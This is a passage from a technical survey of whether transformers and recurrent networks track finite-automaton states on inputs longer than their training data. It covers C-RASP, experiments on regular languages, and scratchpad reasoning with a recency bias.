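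The parity results show some sharing between lengths. When trained only on length 30, the transformer needed about 1,200 sequences to learn it. The mixed set of 11,700 sequences has only about 400 of that length, so the shorter ones must have helped.

The factor did track length generalization. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the networks on sequences twice as long as the longest in training and scored them from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Transformers scored close to 0 in every setting, even with the largest training sets. LSTMs trained with a label at every position scored at least 0.98 when the training lengths were fixed or drawn uniformly.

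Recurrence alone does not explain the difference. LSTMs that had to write out the running sums after reading the whole input had a factor near 1 and also failed on longer sequences. Parity LSTMs trained only on the final state were perfect at double length after training on sequences of exactly 10 symbols, but at chance after training on exactly 30. The comparison covers only a few architectures and label formats, so it shows that the two measures go together, but not that low sharing causes the failures.

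### How the three explanations fit together

The count explanation and the idea of separate solutions may describe the same failure. Suppose a parity network receives the proportion of 1s and the position, as in the one-layer construction. A proportion of one half means 10 ones at position 20, so the answer is 0, but it means 11 ones at position 22, so the answer is 1. The answer the MLP learns for this proportion at one position is therefore wrong at the next even position. Unless the MLP recovers the count, it has to learn the answers separately for each position, which would give a low sharing factor and poor results on new lengths.

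Of the three explanations, unseen counts has the most direct support for parity. The construction predicted the failure on unusual symbol frequencies, and the accuracies for different numbers of 1s largely match that prediction. But Liu and colleagues did not check whether the networks compute a count, and the asymmetry at low counts shows that the explanation is incomplete.

Diluted attention better explains the memory unit's errors, specifically on sparse sequences. It cannot be the main problem for parity, where the construction deliberately spreads attention evenly, or for dense sequences, where the relevant write is nearby. Misdirected attention can explain errors on both sparse and dense sequences. The success of training on rare sequences shows that coverage matters here too, but errors remained in 19 of 25 runs, which suggests that coverage is not enough.

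Models that track permutations by doubling also lost accuracy steeply beyond roughly the training length, even though their intermediate variables come from a fixed set. Neither counts nor dilution fully explains this failure. For 100 symbols, doubling needs links that reach 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 places back. For 200 symbols, it also needs a link that reaches 128 places back, which training on sequences of length 100 never requires.

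## Which automata do trained transformers still simulate on longer inputs?

Some transformers keep tracking an automaton's state on inputs much longer than any in their training data. For example, one automaton checks whether a string consists only of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", in any order. Small transformers that learned this task on strings of up to 50 symbols stayed accurate at lengths up to 150. When the blocks were "ab" and "aabb" instead, accuracy fell soon after length 50. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) describes this pair and gives a test that predicts the outcome for any finite automaton.

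### What a transformer can express

Earlier theory asked which automata a transformer can simulate at all if someone chooses the weights well. It mostly dealt with languages, which are sets of strings. A finite automaton with some accepting states defines the language of all strings that it accepts, and theorists call such languages regular. Four classes of regular languages come up repeatedly, and each contains the one before it:

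| Class | Property of the automaton | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | It never returns to a state that it has left | Has an "a" occurred yet? |
| Star-free | Repeating any input enough times stops changing the state | The memory unit, the gridworld |
| Solvable | Its groups can be built up from modular counters | Parity |
| Regular | Any finite automaton | The order of five objects |

(The "R" stands for a relation between elements of the monoid. Two elements are related if further input can turn each into the other.)

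Researchers have placed transformers at different levels of computational power because they made different assumptions about attention and numerical precision. Hahn showed in 2020 that transformers with hard attention recognise only languages in AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. Parity is not in AC⁰, so these transformers cannot recognise it. Transformers with soft attention can go beyond AC⁰ because they can average over all positions, as the one-layer solution for parity does.

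Yang, Chiang and Angluin showed in 2024 that transformers with hard attention are limited to the star-free languages. Jerad and colleagues showed in 2025 that they are limited further, to the R-trivial languages, if attention picks the leftmost position whenever several tie for the highest score. The memory unit, for example, requires finding the latest write. Without position information, all "write a" and "write b" symbols can get the same score, so only a rule that picks the rightmost one finds the latest.

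Precision also matters. If every number in the network has a fixed number of bits, transformers can recognize at most the star-free languages on longer inputs, and Li and Cotterell narrowed this to the R-trivial languages in 2025. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) give an intuitive reason in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*. Attention reads from a store of vectors for the symbols so far. New symbols can add vectors to this store but can't remove any, so the network can't return to an earlier state.

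With about $\log T$ bits, a network can store a count, which lets it simulate a much wider range of automata. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that a network with a form of hard attention that averages over tied positions can recognise every solvable language with the same weights at every length. The proof breaks the automaton down into memory units and counters, and the network needs one layer for each memory unit and eight layers for each counter with a prime modulus. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, the network can't recognise any other regular language.

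The order in which a transformer adds floating-point numbers can affect which languages it can recognise. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud found in 2026 that a fixed-precision transformer that adds from left to right can recognise some languages that are not R-trivial.

None of these classes predicts which languages trained transformers handle on longer inputs. Bracket strings with limited nesting are not R-trivial, but transformers can generalize to longer ones. The memory unit is star-free, but transformers make errors on it.

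### Programs that count

A better predictor comes from C-RASP, a small programming language that Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024. A C-RASP program is a fixed list of lines, each of which has a value at every position of the input. A line can do any of the following:

- check whether the current symbol is, say, "a";
- count the positions so far at which an earlier line was true;
- add counts together or compare them;
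- combine true-or-false lines with "and" and "not".

Here is a program that accepts brackets nested at most two deep, applied to an input that goes wrong at the fifth symbol:

| Line | ( | ( | ) | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of "(" so far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Number of ")" so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Depth (the difference) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Is the depth outside 0 to 2? | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
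| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Accept? | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

The program accepts if the depth is 0 and there have been no violations. After six symbols the depth is 0 again, but the program still can't accept because there has been at least one violation.

A transformer can run such a program using equal-weight attention to count and MLPs to compare. The last count depends on an earlier comparison, so it must come in a later layer. The comparisons use only a few constants, here 0 and 2, which are the same at every input length, but the one-layer solution for parity needs another switch between 0 and 1 for every additional count.

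C-RASP can express some languages that no finite automaton can recognise, such as all strings with more a's than b's, but it can't express parity or the memory unit.

### The link to length generalization

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, studied an idealised learner that fits a transformer to all inputs up to some length, then up to a greater length, and so on. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, these transformers eventually implement the same algorithm, which is also correct on longer inputs.

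The theorem covers transformers without position codes. For networks with absolute position codes, which give each position its own vector, a version of C-RASP with some access to positions replaces plain C-RASP. Position information matters for languages such as (aa)\*, which contains the strings of an even number of a's. This language is not in C-RASP, but a network that can tell odd positions from even ones can easily recognize it.

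The guarantee applies only to an ideal learner. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that this learner is a mathematical selection procedure, so the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the general solution. The theorem also does not prove that training must fail on tasks outside C-RASP. The evidence for such failures is experimental.

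### A test for any finite automaton

It was unclear which regular languages C-RASP contains until Yang and colleagues found a procedure that decides this for any given automaton. The idea is easiest to see with weighted counts. Take a set of states that can all reach one another. Give each input symbol $\sigma$ a whole-number weight $E(\sigma)$ and each state a value $V(q)$, so that every transition from $q$ to $q'$ on $\sigma$ within the set satisfies

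$$V(q') = V(q) + E(\sigma).$$

A running total of the weights then gives the value of the current state, no matter how long the input is. A program can tell two states apart if their values differ.

In the proof, if the weights don't satisfy this equation, some loop of inputs returns the automaton to the same state but changes the total. After enough repetitions of this loop, the total passes every constant in the program, and the program's comparisons then always give the same answer. Unbalanced totals are therefore useless on long inputs.

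Applied to the running examples, the test gives these results:

| Automaton | What constrains the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Two 1s lead back to the same state | The symbol 1 has weight 0 |
| Memory unit | "Write a" has no effect in state a, and likewise for b | Both writes have weight 0 |
| Gridworld | A move into a wall has no effect | L and R have weight 0 |
| Five objects | Repeating any permutation eventually restores the order | Every permutation has weight 0 |
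| Brackets of one type | "(" and then ")" leads back to the same depth | Weights 1 and −1, and the value is the depth |

In the first four, all states get the same value, so no program can tell the states apart on long inputs. None of the four automata used as running examples is in C-RASP.

In both the gridworld and the bracket automaton, each symbol moves the state one step along a short line. The gridworld ignores a move into a wall, so the count of moves can stop matching the current cell. The bracket automaton instead enters a permanent error state when the depth leaves its range.

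When the first round of weights separates only some states, the program can count again, and a symbol's weight may now depend on which group of states the automaton is in. The procedure repeats until a round separates no more states. The language is in C-RASP if every state ends up separated from every other, including those the automaton cannot reach from it. The procedure takes time polynomial in the number of states and symbols.

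### Why (ab+bbaa)\* generalizes and (ab+aabb)\* does not

The notation (ab+bbaa)\* means any sequence of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa". In both languages, the weights have to be 1 for a and −1 for b (or multiples of these), because every block must bring the total back to 0. Here are the totals partway through a block:

| Language | Partial block and its total |
|---|---|
| (ab+bbaa)\* | a: 1; b: −1; bb: −2; bba: −1 |
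| (ab+aabb)\* | a: 1; aa: 2; aab: 1 |

In (ab+bbaa)\*, the states after "b" and after "bba" have the same total, so the program needs a second count to separate them. It can add 1 for each b that brings the total to −2 and subtract 1 for each a that brings the total to 0. This count is 0 after "b" and 1 after "bba", and the final a of "bbaa" resets it to 0. The block "ab" doesn't affect the count, because its total returns to 0 with a b.

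In (ab+aabb)\*, the states after "a" and "aab" have the same total, and no second count can separate them. Any useful count must return to its starting value at the end of both blocks, "ab" and "aabb". The blocks have the same first step, an a that brings the total to 1, and the same last step, a b that brings it to 0. The two middle steps of "aabb" must therefore cancel out, so the count is the same after "aab" as after "a".

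This automaton contains a memory unit. Whether the current block so far is "a" or "aab", the input "ba" leads to the state after "a", and the input "baab" leads to the state after "aab". The two inputs act as "write" symbols, and the network has to keep track of which one came last.

A network could distinguish the states reached after "a" and "aab" just by looking at the previous symbol, which is a in the first case and b in the second. Yang and colleagues deliberately prevented this in their experiments. They argue that a network should still track the state when the input contains symbols that don't change it, and the previous symbol may then give no information about the state.

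### A simpler condition

Yang and colleagues also give a quicker check, which every regular language in C-RASP passes. For any two elements $x$ and $y$ of the language's monoid,

$$(xy^\omega)^\omega x = (xy^\omega)^\omega.$$

Here the product applies its elements from left to right, and $y^\omega$ is the power of $y$ that equals its own square. For the memory unit, take $x = a$ ("write a") and $y = b$ ("write b"). Writing b many times is the same as writing it once, so $y^\omega = b$. Writing a and then b leaves b, so $xy^\omega = b$ and $(xy^\omega)^\omega = b$, which is the right side of the equation. The left side has another $a$ after this, so it equals $a$. The memory unit therefore does not satisfy the equation.

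Parity violates the equation even when $y$ is the identity. If $x$ is "flip", then $x^\omega$ is two flips, which is "keep", and the extra $x$ turns it into "flip". The equation holds exactly when the monoid contains no group with more than one element and no memory unit.

By the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, every finite automaton can be built from memory units and groups. The constant-depth constructions for solvable automata use memory units and modular counters, neither of which generalizes to longer inputs. They can still be used to prove constant depth because the proof allows a different network for each input length.

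Every language in C-RASP satisfies the equation, but some languages outside C-RASP, such as (ab+bba)\*, satisfy it too. The block "ab" requires the weights of a and b to sum to 0, while "bba" requires the weight of a to be −2 times the weight of b, so both weights must be 0.

Yang and colleagues show that a regular language is in C-RASP exactly when its monoid comes from a cascade of bracket automata of limited depth, used in place of memory units and groups. Each automaton in the cascade also takes as input the states of those before it. This class lies strictly between the R-trivial and the star-free languages.

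### The experiment with 125 languages

Yang and colleagues compared these predictions with small GPT-2 models trained on 125 regular languages, some taken from earlier studies and 100 generated from random regular expressions. The models had to output the automaton's state after each symbol. For each language, they sampled 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols and tested the models on strings of up to 500. The models had no position codes and gave each answer at a separator placed after the symbol.

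Transformers stayed near-perfect on languages in C-RASP well beyond the training lengths, but their accuracy on languages outside it fell quickly, typically soon after length 50. Training on ten times as much data made no difference on the 100 generated languages. Transformers trained on a second set of 50 languages with deeper nesting, at lengths up to 200 and tested up to 500, showed the same difference between languages inside and outside C-RASP.

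Yang and colleagues chose which models to report in a way that favoured success. For each language, they tried 54 combinations of size and learning rate, and more if none of these was perfect at the training lengths. They kept the perfect combination that did best on the longest test strings, then trained it from different random starting weights, up to 1,000 times, until five runs were perfect at the training lengths. The main results show the best of these five runs, but the average of all five led to the same conclusion.

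Because the settings were chosen by test accuracy, the results show what a transformer can achieve with a good setup, not what to expect from a typical run. This choice also makes the failures more convincing, because transformers still failed on the languages outside C-RASP with settings chosen the same way.

Yang and colleagues' results are more optimistic than those of Li and Cotterell, who concluded in 2025 that transformers consistently fail on longer inputs for languages outside the R-trivial class. Yang and colleagues point out that Li and Cotterell tested only three languages that are in C-RASP but not R-trivial. Li and Cotterell also trained their networks to classify whole strings as members or non-members, which provides less information than training them to predict the state at every position.

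### Why brackets failed in the 2022 tests

In tests by Liu and colleagues, transformers lost accuracy on brackets with limited nesting when inputs were longer than those in training, although this language can be expressed in C-RASP. With two types of brackets and a maximum depth of four, the state is the list of currently open brackets, which has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible values.

The task can still be written in C-RASP with two types of bracket, as long as a wrong bracket never occurs or leads to a permanent error. For example, a program can count the round brackets opened at depth 3 and subtract those closed at depth 3. The result is 1 if the bracket now open at depth 3 is round, and 0 otherwise. Eight such differences, one for each combination of the four depths and two types, give the full list of open brackets. A solution that works at every length therefore exists, but the networks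 failed to learn it.

There are at least two plausible reasons. The first is that the network has never seen the position codes of longer inputs, which also seemed to hurt accuracy on parity. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out position codes.

The second reason is that the networks may have learned a different solution. They could find the latest bracket that is still open with an attention lookup, as they do for the memory unit, and such lookups become unreliable on longer inputs. Liu and colleagues did not look inside the bracket networks for counts or lookups after the length test, so either reason could be the main one.

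### Variables in a program

The regular languages in these experiments are small. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tests much larger models on lists of assignments to between two and 16 variables. The task has versions with overwriting (star-free), adding (solvable) and swapping (general). In an easier, R-trivial version, every assignment gives a variable its initial value again.

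All four versions come from the same source sequences, so they have the same number of variables and the same assignment positions. Each trained model had 275 million parameters, learned from lists of 8 to 256 assignments, and was tested on lists of up to 64,000.

The comparison includes a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet (GDN), which updates a matrix $S_t$ at every step:

$$S_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top.$$

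When $k_t$ selects one row and the gate $\alpha_t$ is 1, a write strength $\beta_t$ of 1 replaces that row's content with the new vector $v_t$, and a $\beta_t$ of 0 leaves it unchanged. This makes the row a memory unit, and it works at any length because the update doesn't require finding an earlier position. If $\beta_t$ can go up to 2, the update can also reverse the sign of the row, which is useful for parity. The experiments include GDN with a maximum write strength of 1 and of 2, and hybrids that combine each version with attention.

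| Model | Constants and overwriting | Adding | Swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without position codes | fails just beyond the training lengths | fails beyond the training lengths | not fully learned even at the training lengths |
| Transformer with rotary position codes | accurate to about 10 times the training length | fails beyond the training lengths | not fully learned even at the training lengths |
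| GDN, write strength up to 1 | perfect to 64,000 | perfect to 64,000 | fails just beyond the training lengths |
| GDN, write strength up to 2 | perfect to 64,000 | perfect to 64,000 | accurate to about 10 times the training length |

Rotary position codes, common in current language models, let attention depend on the distance between positions. The hybrids performed like the GDN version they contained.

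The first GDN version's success on adding was surprising because Grazzi and colleagues had proved in 2025 that such a model can't track parity if its arithmetic is exact. The benchmark paper shows that rounding can remove this limit. In one hand-built example, a pair of numbers alternates between (9/25, 8/25) and (10/25, 7/25) with each new symbol only because the network rounds each product to the nearest 25th. The example proves that a solution exists, but not that the trained models use it.

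### Two experiments that seem to disagree

The benchmark finds that transformers fail beyond the training lengths even on R-trivial tasks, which according to Yang and colleagues should generalize.

The results for the transformer with rotary position encodings conflict mostly because the studies define success differently. The model stayed accurate to about ten times the training length, which is as far as Yang and colleagues tested their models. They counted a model as successful if it stayed near its original accuracy beyond twice the training length. The benchmark tests up to 250 times the training length, and the same model fails by that standard.

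The transformer without position codes is harder to explain. It resembles the networks of Yang and colleagues most closely, and the theorem of Huang and colleagues covers it directly, but it failed as soon as the lists became longer than those in training. Several differences between the experiments could account for this:

- Yang and colleagues selected the settings that worked best on long inputs, while the benchmark used one model size and a standard amount of training data.
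- Their networks had a label at every position. The benchmark models learned to predict the text of an assignment list and its final state.
- Their languages had two or three symbols in most cases, while the assignment lists contain many variable names and values.

The number of symbols may be especially important, because more symbols can require longer training examples. The theorem guarantees success only when training reaches a sufficient length, and 256 assignments may not be enough.

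### How long the training strings have to be

Transformers with fixed precision and no position codes can recognise only R-trivial languages, and Henry and colleagues calculated a sufficient training length for them. They compared the trained network with an ideal one and built an automaton that reads the input and records the first disagreement between the two. This automaton never returns to a state it has left.

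Suppose one network accepts strings that start with a and contain a later b, while the other also requires another a after that b. Both reject every string of length 1 and first disagree on "ab", so the training data must include strings longer than one symbol to distinguish them.

In general, if the longest path through the comparison automaton has at most $C$ steps, two networks that agree on all strings up to length $C$ agree on every string. Henry and colleagues prove two upper bounds on $C$. One grows exponentially with the size of each attention head. The other is

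$$\binom{r L + |\Sigma|}{|\Sigma|},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers in the trained network, $|\Sigma|$ is the number of symbols, and $r$ depends on the numerical precision. For illustration, with $rL = 20$ and three symbols this gives 1,771, and with six symbols it gives 230,230. These are guarantees for the worst case, and success at shorter lengths is common, as the 125-language experiment shows.

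Random training strings need to be longer than $C$, because not every random symbol moves the comparison automaton forward. Each symbol does so with probability at least $1/|\Sigma|$. The chance that a random string of length $K$ contains enough progress is therefore at least

$$a_C(K) = \Pr\left[\text{Bin}\left(K, \tfrac{1}{|\Sigma|}\right) \ge C\right],$$

where Bin is the number of successes in $K$ independent trials. The error bound on longer strings is inversely proportional to $N \cdot a_C(K)$, where $N$ is the number of training strings.

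With two symbols and $C = 10$, this probability is about 0.001 at length 10, 0.59 at length 20 and 0.98 at length 30. Increasing the length from 10 to 20 therefore achieves the same bound with about 1/600 as many strings, while going from 20 to 30 reduces the number by only another 40%. Henry and colleagues report that experiments on strings five times longer than those in training support using longer examples.

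According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), no algorithm can compute a training length sufficient for generalization to longer inputs for every C-RASP program. For a finite-precision fragment of C-RASP, a tight exponential bound exists. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, by contrast, transformers generalized to longer inputs rather quickly.

### Does pretraining change the pattern?

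Pretraining on huge amounts of text might teach large language models more general solutions to state-tracking tasks. *Born a Transformer, Always a Transformer?* (Jobanputra et al., 2025) examines how pretraining affects what transformers can do. Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that C-RASP ultimately limits pretrained models too, but add that a precise study of regular languages is still missing.

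The pretrained models in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* mostly fit this pattern. Two versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, did well when variables kept their initial values, reached only about 90% accuracy when the program overwrote them, and performed at chance when it swapped them, even on short lists. One version was a transformer and the other combined attention with recurrent GDN layers, so adding recurrent layers was not enough to solve the problem. All the pretrained models did worse than their architectures theoretically allow and worse than models trained directly on the task.

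These scores also depend on wording. The benchmark presents the same assignments in six formats, and the reported score is the best of the six. Small models scored almost perfectly when the constants appeared as "magic numbers" in a passage of text, but close to chance when the same constants appeared as entries in a spreadsheet. A model that fails on one format may be misreading the task rather than failing to track the state.

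The commercial models fit this pattern less well. They did well on overwriting, a memory-unit task that lies outside C-RASP, but fell to chance on long lists of additions or swaps. Their success on overwriting doesn't show that a transformer can track a memory unit at any length in a single pass, because these models may use position information and may write out intermediate steps before they answer.

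## Does writing out each intermediate state restore robustness?

A language model that writes out its intermediate steps doesn't have to compute the hundredth state in a single pass. It can write the first state, read it back to compute the second, and so on. Researchers call the written steps a scratchpad or a chain of thought. Liu and colleagues tried this to fix the failures on unusual symbol frequencies and longer inputs, and it worked only when they also changed the attention scores.

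### Mixing the states in with the symbols

For scratchpad training, Liu and colleagues gave the network a sequence in which symbols and states alternate:

$$\sigma_1, q_1, \sigma_2, q_2, \dots, q_{T-1}, \sigma_T.$$

At the position of $\sigma_t$, the network has to output $q_t$. The loss counts only these outputs and skips the positions that hold states, because what follows a state is a random new symbol. For parity, the input 1, 0, 1 becomes 1 [1] 0 [1] 1 [0], with the states in brackets, and the network has to solve these problems:

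| The network reads | It has to output |
|---|---|
| 1 | [1] |
| 1 [1] 0 | [1] |
| 1 [1] 0 [1] 1 | [0] |

During training, the sequence already contains the correct states, so the network can still process all positions in parallel. At test time the network gets only the symbols. It reads the first symbol and outputs a state, which goes into the sequence before the second symbol, and so on to the end.

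Without a scratchpad, a transformer computing the parity of 100 bits has to produce one output that depends on all of them. With a scratchpad, each output depends on the previous state and the current symbol, which are neighbouring tokens, so the network only has to learn four transitions and the number of 1s doesn't matter. But each state takes a full pass through the layers, so $T$ symbols take $T$ passes, and the solution is no longer a shortcut in terms of depth.

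### Why the scratchpad needs a recency bias

Liu and colleagues point out that a model trained to write out each state can ignore those states and learn the counting solution for parity again. Every position can still see all the earlier symbols, so this solution fits the training data as well as it did before. In their experiments, a scratchpad alone did not improve performance on inputs longer than those in training.

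They therefore added a recency bias, which lowers the attention scores of distant positions. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, had designed it to help ordinary language models read texts longer than their training texts. It changes the score $s_{t,j}$ that position $t$ gives to position $j$ into

$$s_{t,j} - m\,(t-j).$$

The slope $m$ is fixed and differs between attention heads. With eight heads, Press and colleagues used the slopes 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. When they trained the slopes instead, the models did not extrapolate well. Their penalty also replaces position codes, so long inputs have no unfamiliar codes.

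The penalty comes before the softmax, so it multiplies a token's weight, relative to the current token's, by $e^{-m(t-j)}$. For a token ten places back, this factor is 0.7% in the steepest head and 96% in the flattest. If all the original scores are equal, the steepest head puts about 63% of its weight on the last two tokens. In the interleaved sequence, these are the current symbol and the previous state, the only inputs to the transition rule. Adding symbols at the start of the sequence hardly affects this head, because its total weight on tokens more than ten places back is below 1%.

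The bias makes the step-by-step solution easier to find but doesn't enforce it. In the flattest head, a token 79 places back still has 73% of the weight of the current one, so the network could still make a rough count over the 40 bits of a training sequence. Liu and colleagues describe the bias as a softer version of a rule that lets the network see only the current symbol and state, which forces it to be recurrent.

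With both a scratchpad and a recency bias, transformers passed the tests that single-pass transformers had failed. They stayed perfectly accurate on parity at every tested share of 1s, and on parity and nested brackets at lengths up to 128. Liu and colleagues do not expect the recency bias to help without the scratchpad, because the parity of a sequence depends as much on its first bit as on its last. Recurrent networks have a built-in tendency to update a state at every step, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call "induction bias", after the induction step in a mathematical proof. The scratchpad and recency bias together give a transformer something similar.

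### The circuit in models that write states

Interleaving keeps the required state and symbol next to each other. But language models usually receive the whole input first and write their steps afterwards, so they have to find the next symbol in the input. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* studies small GPT-2 models in this format. Each sequence lists all the symbols, then a separator, then the states so far. The symbols come from one of three 60-element groups: the counter modulo 60, A5, or A4 combined with a counter modulo 5.

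At the lengths covered by training, these models wrote almost perfect state sequences for all three groups, even when a sequence had 100 times as many symbols as the network had layers. When each training sequence used symbols from only one subset of a group and the test sequences mixed subsets, the transformers were still perfect, but the LSTM failed. Recurrence therefore doesn't protect against every change in the input, although this LSTM never read its own states back as text.

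To find which components compute the next state, the researchers used activation patching on A5 sequences of ten symbols. The first MLP mattered at the position of the current symbol, and the last few MLPs at the last written state. On their account, the first MLP prepares the symbol, attention heads carry it to the last written state, and the late MLPs combine the two into the next state. Patching a single attention head had little effect, but the transfer is still necessary. When the researchers hid the current symbol from the last position, a probe's accuracy for that symbol fell from over 90% to nearly zero.

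The final MLP layer accounts for 72% of the rise in the correct state's score. The 60 symbols and 60 states form 3,600 pairs, and exactly 60 pairs lead to each state. For each neuron, the researchers took the 60 pairs for which it contributed most and counted how many led to the same state. They assigned the neuron to a state if at least 12 did. This threshold is generous, though chance would give only one. By this measure, they could assign 90% of the neurons in the final layer to a state, and about 15% matched a state perfectly.

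They also compared the sets of active neurons, $A$ and $B$, for pairs of prompts, using the overlap

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

This value should be 1 if both prompts lead to the same state and 0 if they lead to different states. The averages were close to these values at every step, and the researchers conclude that the model has recovered the automaton.

On average, a step activated only about a quarter of the neurons assigned to the resulting state, and the researchers infer that different steps use partly different neurons. An automaton applies the same rule at every step, but the network may have learned something closer to a set of similar rules.

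Errors in the scratchpad provide stronger evidence that the models use the states they write. A wrong last state cut accuracy on the next output to 1.7%, while a wrong earlier state had almost no effect. A faithful simulator would behave the same way, because applying the right permutation to the wrong state always gives a wrong result.

The models nevertheless failed on longer inputs. A model without position codes, trained on sequences of up to 20 symbols, got every state right in 99% of sequences at length 20, in 24% at length 24 and in none at length 30. The LSTM was perfect at all these lengths. These models clearly depend on the written states, whereas Liu and colleagues attributed the failures they saw without a recency bias to networks ignoring those states. A more likely cause here is difficulty retrieving the right input symbol. To write state 24, the model has to find the 24th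 symbol, and nothing in the input marks it as the 24th.

### When every step has a name

In the LEGO task, each step is labelled with a variable name. A chain of two steps looks like $x_1 = g_1(x_0)$, $x_2 = g_2(x_1)$, where each $g$ is an action, such as "add 3". The written states follow as $x_0 = 2$, $x_1 = 5$ and so on. After writing the value of $x_1$, the model needs the equation with $x_1$ on its right-hand side, which it can find by matching the variable name, wherever the equation appears.

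*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to do this, and that how far the skill extends depends on the group. The proof covers two cases:

- **Simply transitive actions.** For any two states, exactly one action leads from the first to the second. In the counter modulo 6, only "add 3" leads from 2 to 5.
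- **Symmetric-group actions.** The actions are all permutations of $n$ objects, and the state is the place of one object. With five objects, 24 of the 120 permutations take it from place 2 to place 5.

Training in the simply transitive case has two stages. The first uses single-step chains, so the input contains only the two relevant clauses. Equal attention to both is enough, and the MLP learns to apply an action to a state. The second stage freezes the MLP and uses two-step chains. These include an irrelevant equation, so attention has to learn to pick out the relevant one.

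The MLP's job doesn't change on longer chains, but attention has more irrelevant clauses to exclude. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the attention goes to irrelevant clauses on two-step chains. Leaving out constant factors, the fraction on a chain of $L$ steps is then at most

$$\frac{L\varepsilon}{L\varepsilon + 1}.$$

At 100 steps, this is 9% with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 50% with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The paper calls a small $\varepsilon$ attention concentration. For simply transitive actions, $\varepsilon$ shrinks as a power of the vocabulary size $d$, so a model trained on one and two steps is accurate on chains of up to about $d^{c}$ steps, for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1. For symmetric groups, the proof only shows that $\varepsilon$ falls to a small constant, which is enough to double the length.

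The paper attributes the difference partly to distractors, which are irrelevant equations whose action happens to give the right next state. A model that attends to a distractor still answers correctly, so training does less to correct it. This explains less of the difference than it seems to, because distractors are about equally common in both kinds of group. If actions are drawn uniformly, a random equation gives the right next state with probability $(n-1)!/n! = 1/n$ for the symmetric group, and $1/n$ for a simply transitive group with $n$ states. That is one in six for a counter modulo 6 and one in five for permutations of five objects.

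The proof also shows that, in the symmetric case, the trained MLP responds much more strongly to the action than to the state, which makes it harder to keep attention balanced between the two clauses. This imbalance may matter more than the number of distractors.

A one-layer transformer with two heads was trained on chains of five steps and had to generate all the states itself at test time. It was almost perfect up to 160 steps on the counter modulo 6, but on permutations of five objects it handled only chains a constant factor longer than those in training. Attention to the right equation weakened along the chain for the permutations but stayed fairly even for the counter. Shuffling the equations did not disturb the attention pattern, which confirms that the model looks up variables by name rather than position.

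Self-training produced a model that matched the counter's performance up to 160 steps. The model trained on five-step chains wrote out solutions for ten-step chains, which became training data for the next round. Two more rounds raised the length to 20 and then 40 steps. The paper proves that, in its simplified setting, each doubling works until the chain uses every variable name.

The guarantee covers permutations of five or more objects, for which one layer is enough with written states, while a fixed depth is almost certainly not enough in a single pass. However, the proof makes learning easier than usual by keeping most of the attention weights at zero throughout training and by training the MLP and the attention separately. The variable names also make retrieval much simpler than it is with a plain string of symbols.

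### What the written states cost

An eight-layer transformer outputs all the states of a 100-symbol input in one pass. With a scratchpad, it needs 100 passes, or 800 layers in sequence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up the shortcut's computational advantage entirely.

Writing out every small update can also waste computation and fill the context window, according to *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), a model that carried its states in internal vectors kept its context at a constant size and extrapolated better on parity and variable tracking than a model that wrote out its steps.

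Training a model to write out each state requires the correct intermediate states as text, which much real data lacks. Partial labels may not be enough. A model that writes only whether a counter modulo 4 is at zero cannot determine its next answer from that output and the next symbol, though single-pass networks learned from such labels with high accuracy.

Errors also accumulate. If each step is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $T$ states are right with probability $p^T$:

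| Accuracy per step | All of 100 states right | All of 1,000 states right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

The effect of one error depends on the automaton. In the memory unit, the next "write" erases it. With permutations, a wrong state stays wrong at least until another error corrects it. In parity, a second error cancels the first, so with 99.9% accuracy per step, the thousandth state is right about 57% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. A single-pass network can also make many errors, but a wrong output at one position doesn't become the input for the next.

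The table assumes that accuracy per step stays the same on longer inputs, but this did not hold for the models that wrote their states after the whole input. Getting every state right in 99% of sequences at length 20 implies about 99.95% accuracy per step, and at that rate 98.5% of sequences would still be right at length 30. The actual figure was zero, so accumulated errors alone cannot explain the failure.

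Training on scratchpads with deliberate errors can reduce the damage from a wrong written state, but doesn't eliminate it. When the last written state was wrong, models trained this way predicted the correct next state 89.6% of the time, compared with 1.7% before. They seem to recover the true state from their internal vectors at the previous step, because accuracy collapsed when the researchers blocked access to those vectors.

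Writing out each intermediate state is worth the extra time when inputs may be longer than the training data or distributed differently, every symbol affects the answer, and correctness matters more than speed. It also requires very high accuracy at each step and an input format in which the model can reliably find the next symbol. A single pass is much faster and often just as accurate for short inputs that resemble the training data, and for automata in C-RASP, where single-pass transformers can already generalize to longer inputs.

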